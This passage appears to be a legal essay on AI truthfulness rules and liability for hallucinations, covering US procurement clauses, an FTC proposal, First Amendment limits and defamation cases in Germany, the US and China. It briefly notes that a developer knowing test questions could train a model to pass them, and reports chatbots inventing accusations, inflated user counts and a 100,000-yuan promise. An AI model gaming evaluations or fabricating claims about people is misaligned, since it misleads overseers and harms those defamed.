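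The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that its developer not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

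The order mainly targets deliberate steering. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. The first principle also covers hallucination, although nobody intends it. Read literally, "shall be truthful" is a duty of result that no language model can meet. The order softens this by requiring the guidance to "account for technical limitations", so a vendor's duties in practice depend on the guidance and the contract.

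### What a vendor hands over, and who judges it

The guidance came from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
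- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three. Agencies can ask for more if the intended use calls for it, such as the standing instructions for how a model should respond when reliable information is incomplete. They can also request political bias test results, accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and a list of changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. The memo sets no minimum score for any of these tests. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

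The agency that buys the model decides whether it complies. No outside laboratory has to test the model first, and there is no central approval like China's filing. The memo tells agencies to take into account that a reseller may struggle to get the necessary information from the developer.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. Under the order, the vendor must then pay to take the system out of service (the *decommissioning costs*). Only the government can enforce these terms. If an agency's chatbot repeated the false sentence about Dr Oldewick, she could report it, but the order gives her no right to sue.

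### How agencies have written the rule into contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a Department of Energy letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause that makes truth-seeking a duty of conduct. The contractor must use "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, including suitable benchmarks and safeguards against hallucination. It must also document the subjects on which the system is less reliable.

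One wrong answer does not breach this clause, but if the department reports "repeated or systemic" errors, the contractor must take reasonable steps to correct them at its own expense. It must also check every year that the system still complies. A contractor that fails to fix a serious breach in time may lose payment and receive a poor performance record, which could hurt its bids for other government work.

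The letter also tells contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in their requirements. This goes further than the White House memo, although each officer must choose the thresholds. The letter does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, took longer to settle its wording. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required "commercial efforts to ensure" that a system followed both principles. The June draft dropped the reference to efforts and required contractors to ensure compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). One objection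 from contractors was that a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot guarantee that model's neutrality (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

The GSA then weakened its requirement. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). China's regulator made a similar change in 2023, when it replaced "true and accurate" with "effective measures". However, the GSA's sentence continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It is unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also qualifies this second "must". If it doesn't, a single overconfident answer could breach the contract.

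The final clause lets the government run automated tests for truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend the model at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a change that materially reduces the truthfulness of the output. But the clause limits the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order, so the vendor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order.

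### Checking an answer about the origin of Covid-19

A health agency testing a chatbot for its staff might ask it whether the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The question is both medical and historical, and it divides Americans politically. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared important data.

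An acceptable answer might read like this invented one:

*The origin is not known. A World Health Organization expert group found that most of the available evidence points to animals, while the CIA leans towards a laboratory, with low confidence. Missing data from China make the question hard to settle.*

The truth-seeking principle seems to require each of these statements to be correct and the first sentence to state the uncertainty. Neutrality requires the model to judge both theories by the same standard of evidence, but not to give them equal space or to please both parties.

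The Energy Department's clause mentions two kinds of test that would help. A *prompt-pair test* puts matching questions from opposite sides and compares the answers. An *ambiguity test* checks whether a model treats open questions differently from settled ones. An assessor could combine them with an ordinary fact check:

| Check | What to ask | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The original question, in several wordings | A false statement, such as that the CIA is certain |
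| Uncertainty | The same question | Presenting either theory as proven |
| Prompt pair | "What is the best evidence for a laboratory origin?" and the same for an animal origin | Refusing or lecturing on only one side |
| Settled fact | "In which city did doctors first identify the disease?" | Hedging about Wuhan |
| User's politics | The original question from a self-described Republican, then a Democrat | Changing the facts to suit the user |

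The assessor needs to repeat each question many times. Suppose the model refuses 4 out of 20 requests for evidence of a laboratory origin and 6 out of 20 for evidence of an animal origin. If the model treated both requests alike, a gap at least this large would still appear more than half the time. With 40 and 60 refusals out of 200 requests each, such a gap would appear only about one time in 40.

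Assessors can misread the results of prompt pairs if they expect symmetrical answers to every pair. A model asked for the best evidence that vaccines cause autism, and then for the best evidence that they don't, should give very different answers, because large studies have found no link. Marking that difference as bias would penalise the model for being truthful. Before the test, someone who knows the research should write down which differences the evidence justifies.

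### The dispute over state laws and "truthful outputs"

On 11 December 2025, the day the White House issued its purchasing guidance, Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC published a proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late.

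Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be deceiving customers, in breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act, if they reasonably expect its model to aim for accurate answers and it secretly steers the model towards another goal. This would make it harder for a provider to avoid the law by staying silent about accuracy. But the theory concerns what a company is trying to achieve, so it would not normally cover an accidental falsehood like the one about Dr Oldewick.

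The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law. A company could be liable under such a law for *disparate impact*, where an apparently neutral system puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains the FTC's concern that the company might suppress a correct result to avoid liability. The FTC argues that complying with the state law would be no defence, and that federal law overrides the state law where the two conflict.

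The FTC weakens this argument by accepting that a company may be able to avoid deceiving customers if it truthfully tells them what its model aims to do. A company could then adjust its model to obey Colorado's law and comply with Section 5 by disclosing the adjustment. A court would probably find a conflict only if the state law prevented adequate disclosure or required the company to mislead customers.

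The FTC also assumes that the output was truthful before the company altered it. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) disputes this, arguing that developers have to steer a raw model towards truthful answers in the first place. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* points out that correcting bias does not always reduce accuracy. For example, if past recruiters underrated nurses who trained abroad, a hiring tool that copies their decisions will also underrate those nurses, and correcting it would make it better at identifying who can do the job. Other adjustments could make predictions less accurate, so an assessor has to test each system.

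The FTC took comments until 31 July and had apparently not adopted a final statement by early December. Even a final statement would only set out how the FTC reads the law, which courts would not have to accept. The Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit over Colorado's law in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had repealed its original rules by the time the FTC published its proposal. The proposal refers to a "recently revised" law.

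Congress could settle much of the dispute by overriding state AI laws itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC a year later that the agency could not override state laws that Congress had left in place.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, prevents US governments from punishing a statement just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which a man had been convicted of lying about receiving the Medal of Honor. The government can still punish some harmful falsehoods, such as fraud, and defamation has its own constitutional rules. But a general law fining AI providers for every factual error would probably be unconstitutional.

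The government also has little power to dictate what private speakers publish. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court rejected a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. A law requiring every public chatbot to be politically neutral would face the same objection. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies *Moody* to chatbots, together with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full First Amendment protection.

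The Supreme Court has not decided whether a language model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case for protection is probably strongest where developers deliberately shape answers, for example by writing instructions on how a model should discuss abortion. It is weaker for a made-up birthday, which does not express anyone's view. The deliberate choices that the administration most wants to stop may therefore have more protection than accidental errors. Users may also have their own right to receive the answers, whoever or whatever wrote them.

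The government has more freedom when it buys something for its own use. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let it fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. An agency can similarly ask for a model that gives its staff neutral summaries. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that the government could not require groups to declare their opposition to prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS, because that condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme.

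Developers often sell the same model to the government and the public. Separate instructions for the agency's version affect only what the agency bought, but a contract that controls how the developer trains the shared model is easier to challenge because it could change the answers everyone else gets. The GSA's wording, "design, train, and configure", covers both instructions and training. A vendor would also have a strong case if an agency cancelled its contract to punish the vendor's public criticism, because *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) protects government contractors against such retaliation.

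The FTC's proposal is not a purchasing condition, so the government does not have the extra freedom it has as a buyer. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, and the FTC can act against a company that falsely advertises a model as neutral. EFF argues that the proposal goes too far because it would make the FTC an "arbiter" of which outputs are accurate enough. EFF also fears *jawboning*, in which officials use vague threats to pressure companies into changing what they publish. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

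### Who decides what is neutral

Public bodies have good reason to demand models that do not distort the facts. A customer who distrusts a chatbot can switch to another, but someone applying for a disability benefit cannot choose which model the agency uses to summarise the application, and the official reading the summary may not notice what the model left out. Asking for the developer's instructions and test results makes it easier to find out whether a model has been covertly steered to favour any party. Admitting uncertainty also counts in a model's favour under the truth-seeking principle, but not in most accuracy tests.

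Officials could treat disagreement with the government as bias. The order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its description of DEI, but how much lenders or employers discriminate is partly a factual question. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models at the signing. Official views on science can also change for political reasons. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to call the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" unsupported by evidence. After that, a model that correctly reported the research could have contradicted the agency that was paying to use it. China's "mainstream perception" test carries a similar risk, although American vendors can sue the government and sell to other customers.

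The GSA's final clause reduces this danger but does not remove it. It drops the list of principles but still allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term it does not clearly define. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the phrase "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the new wording a better balance, but thought it still left officials some room to coerce vendors.

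Secret tests would make such pressure hard to detect. Under the GSA's March draft, the government did not have to disclose its benchmarks or methods, even to a vendor whose model had failed. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, which is a reason to keep them secret. But an agency could publish each set after using it, along with the marking criteria and the model's answers. The vendor could then challenge a bad mark, and outside experts could check whether the agency had penalised the model for an error or for stating an unwelcome fact.

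## Bringing or defending a claim over a false statement about someone

Dr Oldewick will probably learn of the chatbot's false sentence about her licence only after a patient has read it. She can ask for a correction under data protection law, and she can also sue for defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a falsehood. Companies can sue too, although the GDPR does not protect them.

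A claim over a false statement about someone protects what German lawyers call a personality right and Chinese lawyers call a right to reputation. In all three jurisdictions, the outcome depends on whether the statement is the provider's own and whether it is false and damaging, but the claimant does not always have to prove it is false. How careful the provider had to be depends on the country and the remedy the claimant seeks.

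### Whose statement it is

Courts do not usually treat a search engine as the author of the pages it links to. Google tried to rely on this principle in Munich in 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the language-model summaries it shows above its search results.

On 20 January, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search, according to the official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026). The overview and a similar one six days later accused the publisher of subscription traps, of billing people after telephone calls that never took place and of often changing its name. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the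 publisher.

The publisher and its parent company complained to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February. On 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued an injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the claims.

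PPC Land sets out the court's three reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements:

- Google's system wrote in its own words and followed its own structure. It answered the query with "Yes", grouped the alleged tricks under headings and advised readers what to do.
- The overviews contained claims that no cited page made, above all the connection with the other companies.
- If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would have had no adequate remedy. They could not sue the authors of the cited pages, who had never made the claims.

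Google relied on a 2018 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice excused search engines from checking content in advance, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court replied that people can navigate the internet with ordinary links. It also thought Google could easily compare an overview with the pages it cites. Google could not use the Digital Services Act's protection for businesses that host other people's content, because the text was Google's own.

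Four days later, another German court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a different view of who controls such summaries. A perfume company wanted to stop a search engine's AI features from listing cheap imitations of its brands. The court refused, finding that the operator only provided the technical means for presenting other websites' content and did not steer the content of the summaries. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* treats the two rulings as contradictory.

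A court could accept both the Berlin and Munich results. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and EU trademark law applies only if a company uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also repeated comparisons that other websites had actually made. But the judges disagree about whether the operator controls the text, and for invented statements the Munich view is more convincing. Google can't foresee every sentence, but it chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides whether an overview appears.

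Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* in June that the Munich ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. An appeal can go no further than Munich's higher regional court, because German injunction cases do not reach the Federal Court of Justice. The Federal Court of Justice may still consider AI summaries in a different case. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair competition law in May and allowed an appeal.

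Chinese law also limits online platforms' liability for their users' posts. Under the Civil Code, a platform is generally liable only if it knew or should have known about the violation, or failed to act after a complaint. Cheng (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *On Generative Artificial Intelligence's Tort Liability for Infringement of Right to Reputation* that chatbot providers cannot use this defence, because they choose the training data and design the system that writes the answer. Other Chinese scholars object that a provider has less control over a chatbot's answers than a publisher has over its articles.

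At least one Chinese court has held an AI provider liable for defamation. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* reports that the court ordered Baidu, the search company, to apologize after its AI falsely stated that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and does not name the court or give its reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges treated the answer as Baidu's own statement or blamed the company for something else, such as a slow response.

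In the United States, the main obstacle at this stage could be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that *someone else* provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the author but usually not Facebook. Cheng's review of the American debate describes three positions on generated text:

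- Some scholars would protect providers because a model only recombines what other people have written.
- Eugene Volokh, a law professor, would not. Someone who builds an accusation out of words copied from many web pages has still written the accusation, and protecting the provider could leave the victim with nobody to sue.
- Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley would look at how the system works. A passage copied from a website would probably qualify for protection and newly written text would not. Summaries of search results are the uncertain cases.

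Volokh's view seems right for hallucinations. Nobody else provided the information that Dr Oldewick lost her licence, so Section 230 should not protect a provider whose chatbot made it up. The provider would have a better argument if the chatbot had accurately quoted a false blog post. A 2023 Senate bill would have removed the protection for generative AI altogether, but it did not become law. Courts have had few chances to decide whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. OpenAI won the best-known American case on other grounds, and Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a similar claim in 2026.

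### Showing that it is false and damaging

In Germany, a company that makes a damaging factual claim generally has to prove that it is true. Google pointed to bad customer reviews of the publisher, but the Munich court found that these complained of poor service and did not prove that the publisher tricked people into subscriptions. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) that the claimant must prove the statement is false, at least when a newspaper writes about a matter of public concern. If that burden fell on Dr Oldewick, she could easily prove that she still has her licence, but it would be much harder to prove that she never falsified a patient's records.

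Opinions are harder to challenge in court because nobody can prove them true or false. The Munich court classed the statement about "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is poorly reasoned. But the publishers won on this point because the opinion rested on an invented connection with other companies. The court also gave machine-written opinions less protection than human ones. It called the opinion "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

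The publishers lost on two claims. They objected to a statement that one of them worked with a debt collection agency, but the court did not find it damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. They also wanted to ban the allegation that they sold subscriptions and collected payments unethically, but neither overview contained it. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not ban an inference that readers did not have to draw from the text.

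A Frankfurt court dismissed a surgeon's case against Google in September 2025 because it found that the AI Overview at issue was not false. The court accepted that a false AI Overview could break competition law.

The false statement must also reach someone other than the person it describes. If Dr Oldewick asks a chatbot about herself and nobody else sees the answer, she probably has no claim. Cheng would generally apply this rule in China too, and would not let her create a claim by forwarding the answer to friends. She should therefore find the patient who read the sentence and ask for a copy of the whole conversation.

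The user's prompt also matters. Cheng borrows an example from Henderson and colleagues about a man called Brian Lee. If a user asks which crimes Lee has committed and the chatbot invents a robbery, that is a false statement of fact. If the user asks for a story in which Lee commits a robbery, the output is fiction, and only a user who passes it off as true should be liable. A request for facts to support the claim that Lee committed a robbery is harder to classify, because the user may believe the claim or may just want a story.

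Conservative activist Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google lists 22 false outputs from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google argued that he had not identified who read them, but has not argued that any of them are true. In Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the judge let the case continue. Two people had approached Starbuck about things they had read, and he alleged that others, including his children and colleagues, had seen false outputs.

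Starbuck also alleged that Google's AI had told him it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was calling the system unreliable while relying on what it told him. The judge accepted the figure for the time being, because at this stage a Delaware court only asks whether a claim could possibly succeed. The figure is very weak evidence, because a chatbot normally has no access to other users' conversations and an oddly precise number is the kind of detail that models invent. Google's logs would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

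### What a warning is worth

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court gave great weight to warnings. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit over gun rights. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link, and it replied that it could not open web pages. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually invented a story in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Riehl already had the real complaint and found within about an hour and a half that the story was false.

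In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. One of its three grounds was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists the information available to Riehl: ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors.

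Google argued more broadly in Munich that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this because the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. Similarly, German press law already makes a newspaper liable for a false front-page headline even if a careful reader could discover the truth inside. The court added that an overview would be of little use if people had to check every link.

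The two decisions are less at odds than they seem, because the readers were so different. Riehl had the original document and had been warned about exactly what he was trying to do. Most people who see an AI Overview have neither advantage, and a general warning under every answer would not tell them which answer to doubt. A provider that wants to rely on a warning should attach it to the doubtful statement, for example by writing "I could not find this in the medical register".

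Warnings can also count as evidence that the provider took care, even if they do not change what a reader believes. The Georgia court also used them this way, as did the Hangzhou Internet Court in a case about a wrong answer, according to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. The Delaware judge has not yet decided how much weight to give Google's warnings, because nobody had shown which warnings users saw. General warnings may lose force over time. Tedone (2026) points out in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that as people come to trust chatbots, they will be more likely to take the answers as fact despite the warnings.

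### How careful the provider had to be

In Germany and China, a claimant who only wants the falsehood to stop does not have to prove that the provider was careless. Google could not avoid the Munich injunction by showing that its systems were good, although the court left open whether the company would have been liable before anyone complained. Both countries, however, require fault when the claimant wants money.

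Cheng explains how a Chinese court could decide whether a provider was at fault. If the provider broke a legal duty meant to prevent false output, such as the duty to take effective measures in the Interim Measures, the breach itself would count as fault. These are duties of conduct, so one false answer would not prove a breach. If no specific duty applied, or the provider had complied with those that did, the court would ask whether the technology of the time could have prevented the error.

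Cheng would be stricter when web search is switched on. A provider should usually be safe if the answer links to a real web page that supports it, even if the page is wrong. But if the address does not exist, or the claim appears nowhere online, the court could find the provider negligent. This test, which the Munich overviews would probably have failed, is sensible because software can easily check links and another model can compare a claim with its source.

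In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, even when the plaintiff is a private person. Most states therefore ask whether the defendant was negligent. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not refer to spite. The evidence of actual malice must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

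The Supreme Court created this test in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect newspapers that criticised officials, and it is poorly suited to chatbots. A journalist may doubt a story before printing it, but usually nobody at the provider reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A claimant suing a company must also show that the people responsible for the statement acted with actual malice. A public figure will therefore nearly always lose a case over a hallucination that the provider did not know about.

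Walters failed both tests. He did not show what a reasonable company would have done differently, and OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent, but the court replied that accepting this argument would amount to imposing strict liability. The court also held that he was a public figure in debates about gun rights, so he would have needed to prove actual malice even if he had shown negligence.

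A better prepared claimant could answer the point about leading the industry by citing *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios in which an American appeal court held that a whole industry can be careless. Dr Oldewick's lawyer could hire an expert to explain which affordable checks the provider had left out and how often they would have caught a sentence like the one about her.

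A complaint to the provider can matter even more, because the company can no longer claim ignorance afterwards. Starbuck complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs in his lawsuit came later. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesperson said that his claims mostly concerned errors by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, which the company had addressed in 2023, but that does not explain false outputs from the autumn of 2025.

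On 24 July 2026, the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, so the two sides can now demand evidence from each other. Starbuck still has much to prove. The judge had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. A letter about an invented assault would not necessarily prove that Google knew about an invented shooting. Starbuck also relies on AI output stating that Google had deliberately engineered the AI to damage him, which is no better as evidence than the AI's count of users.

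Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales methods. According to the complaint, none of the linked pages contained this claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company does not seem to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial losses. If the company is not a public figure, it will have to prove negligence rather than actual malice, which is harder to prove.

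Google tried to move the Wolf River case to federal court, which large companies often prefer. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline.

### What the claimant can win

The available remedies differ more between countries than the tests of whose statement it is.

| Remedy | Germany | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Available without fault, often within months | Available without fault | Rare before a full trial, because of the First Amendment |
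| Money | Requires fault | Requires fault | Requires negligence, or actual malice for public figures |
| Correction or apology | Courts can order a retraction of false facts | Courts can order an apology | Courts rarely order either, but a voluntary retraction can reduce damages |

The Munich injunction bans Google from making eight statements about one publisher and seven about the other. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach, and if it doesn't pay, the court can order its managers detained. The fines go to the state, not the publishers. Google also has to pay 80% of the legal costs. The court refused to limit the injunction to Germany.

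Google had argued that an injunction was unnecessary because its system no longer produced the disputed text. The court disagreed because the system might produce the same claims again. Under German law, a defendant can address this concern by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statement reappears, but Google had not signed one.

An order to stop making a false statement is difficult to obey when software writes new text for every search, because fine-tuning and filters do not reliably remove every version of the statement. But German courts fine a company for breaching such an order only if it was at fault. If Google can show that it took every reasonable precaution and a banned claim still appeared, it has a good chance of avoiding the fine.

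An American claimant mainly sues for money, and so needs evidence of harm. Walters admitted that the false story had not harmed him, which gave OpenAI its third ground for winning. He also could not claim *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the defendant, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Wolf River has much better evidence. A customer who had read the false claims cancelled a $150,000 contract, even after the company's chief executive explained that they were untrue. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that other former customers gave similar reasons. The company put its losses at $24.7 million for 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. To win close to that amount, it will have to show how many customers left because of Google rather than because of prices, interest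 rates or a competitor.

Dr Oldewick should therefore write to the provider before she sues, whichever country she lives in, and enclose the same evidence as in a data protection request. She should also use the provider's online form, since the publishers' first email to Google had no effect. She should then ask the same question again every few days and save the answers. A provider that receives such a letter should keep its logs, check the sentence against any sources and record what it did to stop the falsehood from returning.

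### Would liability silence useful answers?

A provider earns very little from a single answer, but a false accusation can cost it a great deal. Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers reporting misconduct by named people. Of these, 990 are true and 10 are false, and each false one costs the provider an average of €1,000 in legal expenses. The expected cost is then €10 per answer:

*10 × €1,000 / 1,000 = €10*

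That is far more than the provider could earn from one question, so it might refuse to discuss misconduct at all. Patients would lose 990 true warnings, including some about doctors who have lost their licences. This is a serious objection, and providers have already reacted in a similar way. For example, ChatGPT's block on certain names stopped true statements as well as false ones.

The Munich case offers some evidence against the objection. Google kept showing overviews after the publishers complained, and later versions included a note not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This was more useful than the original falsehood or no answer. But this is only one case, and Google made the change before the judgment, so it is better evidence of the effect of a complaint than of the effect of large damages.

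A duty to check sources could also silence many answers if it applied to everything. The Decoder cites an analysis for the New York Times in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. If Google showed only supported statements, it would have to withhold about half of all its answers even though they were correct:

*0.91 × 0.56 ≈ 0.51*

Defamation law covers only damaging falsehoods about identifiable people and companies, so a provider could apply the strict check only to accusations and let the model answer other questions, such as those about bridges and recipes, as before. The check would have caught the Munich overviews, because the first source they cited did not mention the publisher.

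The objection is stronger against the German rule that the speaker must prove a damaging claim. Some true accusations are hard to prove, such as a complaint that a company ignores its customers' letters. The Munich court banned that claim along with the invented ones because Google could not prove it. A provider could respond by removing criticism whenever a company objects to it, and dishonest companies would benefit most. A safer approach would let chatbots report that customers have made a complaint and link to it, without presenting it as fact.

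American law has the opposite weakness, because a company that can win with warnings has less reason to pay for research into reducing errors. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, praises the Walters ruling for encouraging companies both to warn users and to reduce errors (AEI, 2025), but warnings are much cheaper than research. The actual malice test was also designed to protect debate about public figures, and a false story about a nonexistent ex-wife does not contribute to that debate.

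The risk that a provider will refuse questions about people depends mostly on when it has to pay damages. Large damages for every first mistake would give it a strong reason to refuse. Damages for skipping an easy check, or for repeating a falsehood after a clear complaint, would give it a reason to fix the answer. Fault liability can achieve this if courts require the available checks and do not accept a general warning as a substitute.

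## Claiming for a loss caused by a wrong answer

A false answer can also harm the user who receives it. A patient who reads that Dr Oldewick has lost her licence might cancel an operation, and another user might take the wrong dose of a drug or miss a deadline. Defamation law does not help these users, because the false statement was not about them. They must show that they relied on the answer and suffered a loss as a result, and usually also that the provider was careless or sold a defective product.

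### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a college in Yunnan, and it told him about a campus that does not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the college's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

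The court published an account of its ruling on 29 December 2025. It held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it can't make a binding promise itself or act as the company's agent. The company had not set up the chatbot to offer compensation or agreed to be bound by what it wrote, and Mr Liang had no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that another Chinese chatbot offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for signing the contract.

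Mr Liang also claimed compensation for being misled. Chinese law makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but the court classed the chatbot as a service and applied fault liability. It gave four reasons:

- A general chatbot has no specific purpose, and there is no workable quality standard for inspecting it.
- The information it produces is not normally very dangerous.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control the answers.
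- Strict liability could hold back the AI industry.

The argument about control is weak. A bottling plant can't foresee which bottle will explode either, but it can control how often bottles explode, and strict liability gives it a reason to. The argument about quality standards is stronger, because the tests that Chinese chatbots have to pass before launch barely cover accuracy.

### Three duties and the evidence for them

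Mr Liang alleged only financial loss, so the court could not infer wrongdoing from the loss. To hold the company liable, it had to find that the company had breached a duty of care, and it described three such duties. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (Song and Wang, 2026) reports that the full judgment was not public in February 2026, so lawyers have had to rely on summaries.

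A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. Cheng, commenting in the People's Court Daily, reads this as a duty of result, meaning that a single illegal answer puts the provider at fault. The invented campus was inaccurate but not illegal. The company also showed that it had several layers of safeguards.

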